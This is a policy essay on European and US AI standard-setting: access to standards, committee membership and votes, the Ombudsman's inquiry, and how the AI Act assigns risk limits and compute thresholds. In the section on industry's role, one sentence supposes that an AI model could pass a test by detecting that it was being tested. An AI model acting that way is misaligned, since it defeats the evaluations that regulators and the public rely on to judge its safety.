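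The Third Circuit's ruling is preliminary, and the evidence on lost sales is limited. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, so the versions on UpCodes may have competed little with the ones it was selling. The judges also had no information on how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). They accepted that the public would suffer if a serious loss of income stopped ASTM from improving its standards.

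Copyright owners object to the court's reasoning about the purpose of the use. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges confused UpCodes's stated mission of improving access with what it did with the text. Results in other courts have varied. In a 2024 case between NFPA and UpCodes, a California court found too many disputed facts to decide on fair use, and the parties settled before trial.

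The EU now requires free access, whereas these US rulings only protect people who choose to copy and publish a standard. If neither Malamud's group nor UpCodes published an obscure standard, readers might still have to buy it.

### The Pro Codes Act

The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would resolve some of this uncertainty. A standard incorporated into law would keep its copyright if the standards body let everyone read it online for free. The body wouldn't have to allow downloads or printing, and it could require readers to accept terms and conditions. DIN already offers similar access.

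A version of the bill failed in the House of Representatives in July 2024 because it fell short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. Members reintroduced it in the House in June 2025, and senators from both parties introduced a Senate bill in March 2026, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 April 2026, the day of the European tobacco judgment. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's legislative tracker entry, *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), still showed no progress on the Senate bill beyond its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

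Standards bodies disagree about the bill. NFPA supports it and already lets people read its codes online for free. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) told the subcommittee that the bill would force non-profit organisations to give away their work and would erode copyright. Some supporters of public access think the bill requires too little access. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes passing it with stronger access provisions.

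The bill would secure basic reading access even for standards that nobody else posts. It might also make it harder for groups like Malamud's to publish copies that people can search, download and reuse, because it would strengthen standards bodies' claim to copyright. Researchers would then be worse off overall, while people who only want to check a rule would benefit.

### What free access achieves

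Free access is most useful when a standard contains a limit that nobody has announced. An engineer who read an AI standard could see which baseline the uplift test uses, how long testers try to draw out a dangerous capability, and what result counts as a pass. She could then explain to journalists or legislators what the developer's certificate means.

Being able to read a standard also helps people challenge it in court. If a law requires a test that reflects realistic attacks, a critic can compare the standard with that requirement and ask a judge to consider any mismatch. The other obstacles to challenging a harmonised standard remain, but without the text a critic might never bring a case.

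However, people can usually use these rights only after the committee has finished. Veale told Fortuna that free access doesn't change the way standards on fundamental rights, including those for the AI Act, are written "unaccountably and behind closed doors". Readers get the final number but may get no explanation of why the committee chose it over a stricter one. The court rulings on finished standards don't settle whether readers can see drafts, minutes and membership lists.

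A finished AI standard could state a limit but refer readers to another document for the test, as the standard in *James Elliott* did. It's unclear whether the 2024 ruling would cover that second document, which a critic would need to assess the limit properly.

Standards for catastrophic AI risk also have a reason for secrecy that toy and cigarette standards lack. An attacker might learn from a detailed test of biological capability which steps are difficult and how to recognise success. Regulation 1049/2001 requires EU institutions to refuse access to documents whose release would harm public security, even if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A committee could reduce the conflict between access and security by publishing the limit, the baseline and the scoring rules while keeping the dangerous tasks confidential. Outsiders could then debate how much risk the limit allows,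 but they would have to trust someone else to check that the hidden tasks were hard enough.

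## 2022 to 2026: who takes part and who votes in European standard-setting

People can influence a harmonised standard through a seat in the working group that drafts it or a vote in a national body that adopts it. Free access only lets them read the standard once a committee has finished it. In 2022 the EU decided that only national bodies could cast the main votes on standards it requests. It also pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part, but people still disagree about whether industry dominates JTC 21, the committee for AI.

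### The 2022 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's main law on standard-setting, governs how the Commission requests standards and which groups must have a chance to take part. Until 2022, it left each European standards body to decide who voted. The national bodies voted at CEN and CENELEC. At ETSI, companies are members themselves, and large companies pay higher fees and hold more votes. The Commission complained in its 2022 standardisation strategy that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies that represent everyone with an interest in a standard.

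Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 12 October 2022 to improve the system's governance and integrity, according to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). The resulting amendment, Regulation 2022/2480, has applied since July 2023. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of the national bodies may now decide:

- whether to accept or refuse the request
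- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

If the Commission asked ETSI for a test of dangerous AI capabilities, a developer that belongs to ETSI could propose a test, send engineers to write it, and comment on the draft, but it could not vote on the final text.

The amendment doesn't cover standards that ETSI's members start on their own initiative, determine who sits in the working groups or inside each national body, or give consumer groups and unions a vote. It changed very little for JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC's national members already took these decisions. A company without a vote at European level can join a national body and argue for its position there, and one with offices in several countries can do this in several national bodies.

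The Commission didn't ask ETSI to write the AI Act's standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in* that the EU thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. The group then asked whether CEN and CENELEC were any better.

### Seats without votes

Regulation 1025/2012 tells the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and social stakeholders such as unions. This duty applies when the bodies propose new projects, discuss drafts, take comments and revise existing standards. Annex III of the regulation sets criteria for one organisation in each category to receive EU money. The European Commission gave the yearly averages in its reply to the Ombudsman:

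| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

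These sums total about €4.2 million a year and pay for work on standards of every kind, so only a fraction goes to AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but that long projects, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standardisation still hold them back.

None of the four can vote on a standard, but they can still have real influence in a working group, which tries to reach consensus before anyone votes. SBS's position matters most for risk, because Working Group 2 drafts the standards on AI risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the meetings and can judge when the experts agree. SBS is independent of the largest technology companies, though its members are businesses that will have to follow the standards.

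Formal rights are less useful to people who lack time and experience. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described gathering feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels.

The four organisations also have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, where some of the European text originates. A progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of the committee's draft standards were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified editors for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. A union that first sees such a text in JTC 21 has to argue for changes to wording that others have already negotiated.

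The four categories suit ordinary products better than catastrophic risk, which could harm people who never buy the product or work with it. ANEC probably comes closest to representing these people, but its mandate is to represent consumers. An AI safety group can join a national body if it can pay any fee and spare an expert for several years.

### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members, or whom others clearly described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The other 29 fit none of these groups.

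Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had only one.

In its 2026 reply, the European Commission cited a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The questionnaire covered nationality, gender and the interests people represented. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts.

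| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Source of names | Online profiles and posts | Experts in the working groups |
| Basis for sorting people | Employer | Interests represented |
| Treatment of consultants | Counted with companies | Unclear |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from outside industry |
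| Access to the evidence | Published account of the method | Results on a platform that requires a login |

Both results could be accurate despite their apparent conflict, because a self-employed consultant might answer "independent" on a questionnaire while the campaign group would count the same person with industry. In the campaign group's sample, 65 people worked for neither companies nor consultancies. With all 65 counted as non-industry, industry would lose its majority if only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent.

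The difference matters because a consultant's clients may be AI companies. Consultants in JTC 21 don't have to declare publicly who pays them, so an outsider can't tell which label is fairer.

Each method could also miss some kinds of people more than others. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so a list of 143 names covers about 70% of them at most. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but that seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for work has more reason than a civil servant to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn.

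A questionnaire has the opposite weakness if people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer it. If a committee had 110 experts from industry and 90 from elsewhere, and 40% of the first group and 60% of the second responded, the organisers would receive 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else. People from outside industry would make up 55% of respondents, even though industry held 55% of the seats. The Commission's reply gives no response rate, so readers can't tell from it whether something like this happened.

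The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts. In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it cited the questionnaire but also told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics. The Ombudsman had asked for a list of members with their employers, which would settle the matter much better than either count.

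### Who casts the votes

Each national body has a "mirror committee" that follows the European work and agrees the country's position, so even a reliable headcount of JTC 21's experts wouldn't show who controls the vote. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three mirror committees that publish their membership. More than half of the French committee's members came from industry, and 4% came from civil society. More than half of the British committee's 89 members also came from industry, and two came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

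These figures cover only three countries, and most national bodies publish no comparable data. They are still better evidence than the questionnaire of who has power over the final text, because civil society could fill half the seats in a working group and remain a small minority where countries decide how to vote.

Active members have more influence than the membership totals suggest. An officer who works on AI in one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Multinationals can afford to have active members in several countries at once. An expert told the group about meetings in which people from seven countries raised similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". The expert spoke anonymously, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation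 BEUC, described a similar pattern on the record.

Employees of Microsoft have regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation can't vote as they like and have to present the position that their national committee agreed, but they can choose how forcefully to present it and what to ask in the meeting. In February 2024, Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. This doesn't prove that either company changed a standard, but it is odd for companies to host or sponsor meetings of a committee whose rules they will have to follow.

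A company can also gain influence by writing the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies with an internal policy can offer it as a draft. Several AI developers already have catastrophic-risk policies with capability thresholds they chose themselves. If a committee started from one of these, anyone who wanted a stricter limit would have to persuade the others to change it.

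### The case for industry's central role

The European Commission defends a large role for industry on two grounds. The first is that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and many of them work for AI companies. The second is that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, which give them certainty about their legal duties, so it is reasonable for them to help write the standards.

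Both arguments are good for methods. A committee without engineers from AI companies might write a test that takes months to run, or one that a model could pass by detecting that it was being tested. If firms found the standard unworkable, they would have to prove compliance some other way, which would be hardest for small firms. The Commission also says JTC 21 has clearly more civil society experts than other product safety committees.

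Both arguments are much weaker for limits on harm, where expertise doesn't settle how much harm the public should accept. The argument about users is the weaker of the two, because the people who bear the risk don't use the standard but have the most to lose if it is lax.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, where experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since a committee could keep all its Microsoft engineers and publish who employs them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

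### The Ombudsman's inquiry

These disagreements reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In May 2025, the campaign group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. In late August, the Commission replied to the request, saying it didn't hold the documents. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't.

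The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" to ensure an appropriate level of safety, which bears directly on risk thresholds. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

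The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already defended the system, calling transparency a key principle of standardisation and pointing to CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Critics quote the same code as proof of secrecy, because it asks participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. That rule is narrower than they suggest, since it applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. But another CEN-CENELEC rule keeps working documents, including minutes, within the bodies that take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

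In February 2026, the Commission answered the questions and accepted that it had to monitor the work closely. It refused to accept a public right to see drafts and minutes, and argued as follows:

1. The 2024 ruling on free access covers harmonised standards because they are part of EU law.
2. A standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so before then it has no legal effect and isn't EU law.
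3. Experts' contributions, agendas and minutes aren't EU law either, so the ruling creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them.
4. Disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and the Commission must therefore refuse it.

The second step is sound, because the Court's reasoning in *James Elliott* did depend partly on publication in the Official Journal. The conclusion needs more support, because the 2024 ruling identified one overriding public interest and didn't rule out others. People may have a strong interest in seeing how a committee reached a decision even though its minutes aren't binding. In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted on 30 April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

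The commercial argument also fits some documents better than others. Customers might use a nearly finished draft instead of buying the standard, but minutes seem less likely to reduce sales.

Suppose the minutes of an AI committee showed that members first proposed a limit of two percentage points on uplift, then settled on five after a developer objected to the cost. On the Commission's argument, the public could read the five-point limit once it took effect but might never learn about the two-point proposal. A legislator deciding whether to lodge a formal objection would find that history at least as useful as the final limit.

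Some of this information would be hard to get even if the Commission lost the argument. The right of access covers documents that EU institutions hold, but JTC 21's papers are on a platform that CEN and ISO own. A few Commission officials can log in, but the platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The Commission points out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, though that comes late in the process.

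The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint. The official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also stressed that measures so important to EU law need to be designed transparently, and suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

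The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of wrongdoing and supported the campaign group's main complaint about secrecy. But the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private associations, and can't force anyone to follow a suggestion. The finding that the Commission administered the process properly also doesn't settle whether a committee with this membership should make the "discretionary choices" that Anjinho described at the start.

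### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, while the Ombudsman's inquiry was still open, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The proposal followed an evaluation in mid-2025 and a public consultation that autumn, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a hearing at the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that people were unsure about the legal status of harmonised standards and that the old system adapted poorly to software. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal.

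Speed is the most prominent aim. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The measures would set clearer deadlines, let companies rely on interim documents until the full standard is finished, and allow other standards organisations to help with urgent or specialised work. Four years is still slow for AI, since the Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and a standard that took four years would arrive in May 2027, after several generations of models.

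The proposal would also strengthen the duty to ensure effective participation by small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would place it on national as well as European standards bodies. Including national bodies is probably its most useful change for participation, because they cast the votes and some of their AI committees have almost no members from civil society. Much will depend on whether "effective" participation requires only an invitation to meetings, which charities may not be able to afford to attend, or also funding for experts and a published response to their objections.

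Faster work could help or hurt these groups. Long projects are expensive for them, so shorter ones might let them follow a standard to the end. But the expert who waited nine months for documents would miss about a fifth of a four-year project, compared with an eighth of a six-year one. Deadlines also favour people who arrive with a finished draft.

The Commission wants to write the recent court rulings on access into the regulation and create free public repositories of standards developed under EU law. It also wants to add transparency and accountability requirements for the standards bodies. These requirements could meet some of the Ombudsman's concerns if they cover membership and minutes as well as finished standards.

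The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements for cases where suitable harmonised standards are missing. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about JTC 21's delays but had no plans to adopt common specifications for AI. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

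A common specification would have an advantage for setting a catastrophic-risk limit, because the Commission would have to issue the number itself and answer to Parliament for it. But it would lose some of the expertise and agreement that a committee brings. If officials copied a committee's unfinished draft to meet a deadline, issuing it as the Commission's own would make little difference.

Small businesses were the quickest to object. SMEunited, an association of small firms, warned in a sponsored article, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposed regulation could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited, SBS and a builders' federation welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation.

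Other critics would rather restrict what standards bodies may decide than change who sits on them. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that EU law name subjects that standards may not settle, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights, and that legislators write requirements precisely enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to standards bodies, and thinks this is unlikely to protect fundamental rights. Among other things, it suggests that a benchmarking institute could answer questions that JTC 21 avoids or handles badly, which would add to the committee's work rather than restrict it.

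BEUC's list doesn't mention tolerable risk, but its reasoning applies there too. More seats for consumers and unions would make it harder for a few companies to choose a convenient test or get a weak limit into the text, but they wouldn't give the committee a public mandate to set a limit. The measures EUbusiness describes in the Commission's proposal mostly concern participation, access and speed, and none excludes a subject from standard-setting. Parliament and the member states could add such an exclusion, but they have only begun to examine the proposal, and JTC 21 will probably finish its first AI standards under the existing regulation.

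## 2023 to 2026: what the European AI standards decide and what the AI Act reserves

JTC 21's first standards for the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. A chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon isn't high-risk in this sense unless a company uses it for one of the listed purposes. The Act covers that danger under "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission hasn't yet requested standards on it.

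### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 it replaced this with a second request to match the Act's final text. The second request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, all concerning high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

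The timing partly explains the gap. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states were still negotiating one when the Commission sent the first request. But the second request came almost a year after the Act entered into force and kept the same subjects. Article 40 also provides for requests on general-purpose models, so the Commission could still make one.

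Some of the Commission's instructions affect who sets the limits. It wants standards that keep systems from posing "unacceptable risks" to public interests but doesn't define which risks are unacceptable. On accuracy, it asks for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" both the metrics and the levels their systems achieve. The Commission therefore told the committee to leave much of that choice to companies, but allowed it to define levels for particular kinds of system where it could justify them.

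### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards. The second request gave them until 31 August, ten weeks after the Commission signed it, and they missed that deadline too. The request also gave them two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that the two bodies may publish a draft without the usual formal vote if their national members approve it at the enquiry stage. This saves time, but members may lose their chance to vote on changes the committee makes in response to comments.

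The Commission also sought more time for companies. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes the Commission's proposal to apply the high-risk rules only once harmonised standards and other support tools were available. The rules would have applied by set final dates regardless, but until then, how quickly a private committee worked would have influenced when a public law took effect.

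Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Their amendment of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the delayed standards as one reason for the change. The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators kept control of the timetable, but the committee's delays still postponed the protection people were due under the Act.

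### The first standard in the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, confirms the standard's publication that month and lists the others as still under development. EN 18286 is therefore the first AI standard to give companies a presumption of conformity with part of the Act.

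Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design checks, testing, data management and incident reporting. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. An auditor could use the standard to check that a company has named someone to approve each release and that this person did so, but the audit wouldn't establish that the approved system was safe enough.

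The Commission's request helps keep these questions separate by requiring every standard to list the legal requirements it covers. A standard can't claim to cover a requirement if it only refers to another standard for it. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore shouldn't be able to use that as proof that its system's remaining risk is acceptable.

An international standard on much the same subject, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had assessed whether this standard could cover Article 17 and found it unsuitable. It cited "foundational differences" in what the standard and the Act mean by risk, and a different overall objective for the management system.

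The difference in meaning can change what a company worries about. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 500 applicants a year, and none of them finds out. This barely threatens the company's objectives, since nobody complains and the vacancies still get filled. Under the Act, risk is the probability and severity of harm, so the 500 lost opportunities count whether or not they affect the company. ISO/IEC 42001 does call for organisations to assess effects on people, but the assessment feeds into a system for managing the organisation's own aims.

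The Commission's refusal shows that it can review a standard's substance as well as its format and completeness. It refused a standard backed by international consensus, and its objection was about whose interests risk management should serve. The Commission would need to look at least as closely at any standard that contained a limit on catastrophic risk.

### Who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable

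Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce the risk of a high-risk system until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording does not specify who makes the judgement. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, assigns it to the provider.

According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The medical device standard ISO 14971 has the same phrase, and the approach goes back to Guide 51. DIN's contents list for the draft includes a policy for establishing the criteria, general requirements for them, and a process for setting and updating them.

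VDE, a German engineering association, explains how a provider would apply them. After reducing the risk in the same order as under Guide 51, the provider assesses the overall residual risk. If that risk is acceptable by its criteria, the provider documents it and tells users about it. If not, the provider can't put the system on the market.

Suppose two companies sell software that marks school exams. One sets its acceptable rate of wrongly failed pupils at 1 in 1,000, and the other at 1 in 100. Over 200,000 exams, the first would accept 200 wrongly failed pupils and the second 2,000. Both criteria are objective in that an outsider can check whether the software meets them. The draft's general requirements might rule out the laxer criterion, but its scope gives no number that would do so.

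StandICT.eu acknowledges that defining acceptable residual risk is a key task, and says that many methods exist for health and safety but that methods are lacking for other risks. For example, a medical device maker can compare its criteria with decades of accident records and competing products, while a company deciding how many unfair rejections are acceptable has much less to compare against.

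The Act lets national market surveillance authorities intervene when a provider's system complies with the law but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights. This protects the public from a badly chosen criterion, but an authority will often learn of the problem only after people have used the system.

The Commission's checklist forbids both interpreting the law and leaving room for arbitrary choices. This pushes the committee towards requiring providers to set and justify their own criteria, which is about the only option between a fixed number and no criteria at all. A strict reviewer might still find this too permissive.

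The text could change before publication. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it, with a revised scope, to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. Germany's enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, and DIN (2026) sells the draft for €173.40 or more. The national members may now have the only vote on it, because of a shortcut CEN and CENELEC introduced in 2025.

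### Accuracy and robustness without pass marks

Setting a fixed limit is harder than it looks even for accuracy, which testers can measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

A pass mark based on accuracy could reject the more useful product. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 users of a skin-cancer app have melanoma. An app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 998 times, or 99.8%. A second app finds both cancers but raises 50 false alarms, so it is right 950 times, or 95%. A standard that required 99% accuracy would approve only the first app, which misses both cancers.

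Before anyone can set a pass mark, therefore, someone has to pick the metrics, decide how to balance them (for example, how many false alarms are worth one detected cancer), and choose the people on whom to test the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that all these choices involve value judgements. They expect the European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, to prescribe procedures and leave the important choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities. The standard is unfinished, but their forecast fits the Commission's request and the risk-management draft.

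Robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when its inputs change, is treated similarly. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act gives no metrics or acceptability thresholds for it. The one international document on robustness that CEN and CENELEC had adopted gives only an overview of ways to assess neural networks.

Tamponi and colleagues criticize this restraint, warning that generic standards leave providers too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary choices. Which errors are acceptable depends on how a system is used. A filter that picks videos for children should exclude harmful ones even if it also excludes some good ones, while a shop might prefer a system that catches most shoplifters even if it raises some false alerts. Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared principles and add standards for particular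 fields, supported by benchmarks and a repository of methods that providers could expand.

Their argument shows that committees avoid pass marks in large part because uses differ. Those differences matter much less for catastrophic risk, so a committee working on general-purpose models could feel freer to set a limit than JTC 21 has so far. JTC 21's caution about high-risk systems is therefore weak evidence of what a future committee would do.

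### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Legislators did put a number in the Act for the most powerful models. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six:

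training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. The second model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the first, so the Act allows exceptions both above and below the threshold.

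A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

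The Commission can change the 10²⁵-operation threshold through a delegated act, for example because better algorithms have made training more efficient. Parliament or the member states can block the change, normally within three months. Elected institutions control the threshold, and no standards body has a vote. Engineers may advise on how to count operations or test capabilities, and their advice could change whether a particular model falls above or below the threshold.

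But the line determines only which companies have extra duties. A provider above it must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack, but it can still release the model. Article 55, which lists these duties, sets no limit on the risk that remains after mitigation. The legislators therefore kept control over who must manage catastrophic risk without deciding how much of it is acceptable.

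### A code of practice in place of a standard

Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the current code in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that follow the code define tiers of risk for their own models and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the code too leaves the limits largely to companies.

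The Act provides for two possible successors with stronger legal effect:

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard | Common specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | The Commission |
| Who accepts it | The Commission and a board of member states assess whether it is adequate | The Commission, by citing it in the Official Journal | The Commission, after a committee of member states votes |
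| Legal effect | A way to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| Position for systemic risk in late 2026 | In use | No request, according to the European Parliament in October | Unavailable, because the Commission hasn't requested a standard |

A future standard could cover what the code now covers without an amendment to the Act. The Commission would only have to request the standard, wait for it to be finished and cite it. If the standard copied the code's approach, developers would still choose their own limits, but the Commission would have to start by presuming that a developer who followed the standard had complied. At present, the Commission can ask each developer to show that its limits are adequate.

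If the committee instead wrote specific capability thresholds, meeting them would probably become the easiest way to comply, making them the European limit in practice. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether the Commission asked only for test methods or repeated the broad language of the 2025 request.

### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Common specifications are the Act's fallback, but Article 41 restricts when the Commission can adopt them. The Commission must first have asked for a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that doesn't comply with the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

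For high-risk systems, the first condition for using Article 41 was met when CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline. The last condition, that no harmonised standard is expected within a reasonable period, is now harder to meet because the risk-management draft has reached public enquiry and the new legal dates leave more time to finish it. For systemic risk, the Commission can't use Article 41 until it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to fulfil the request.

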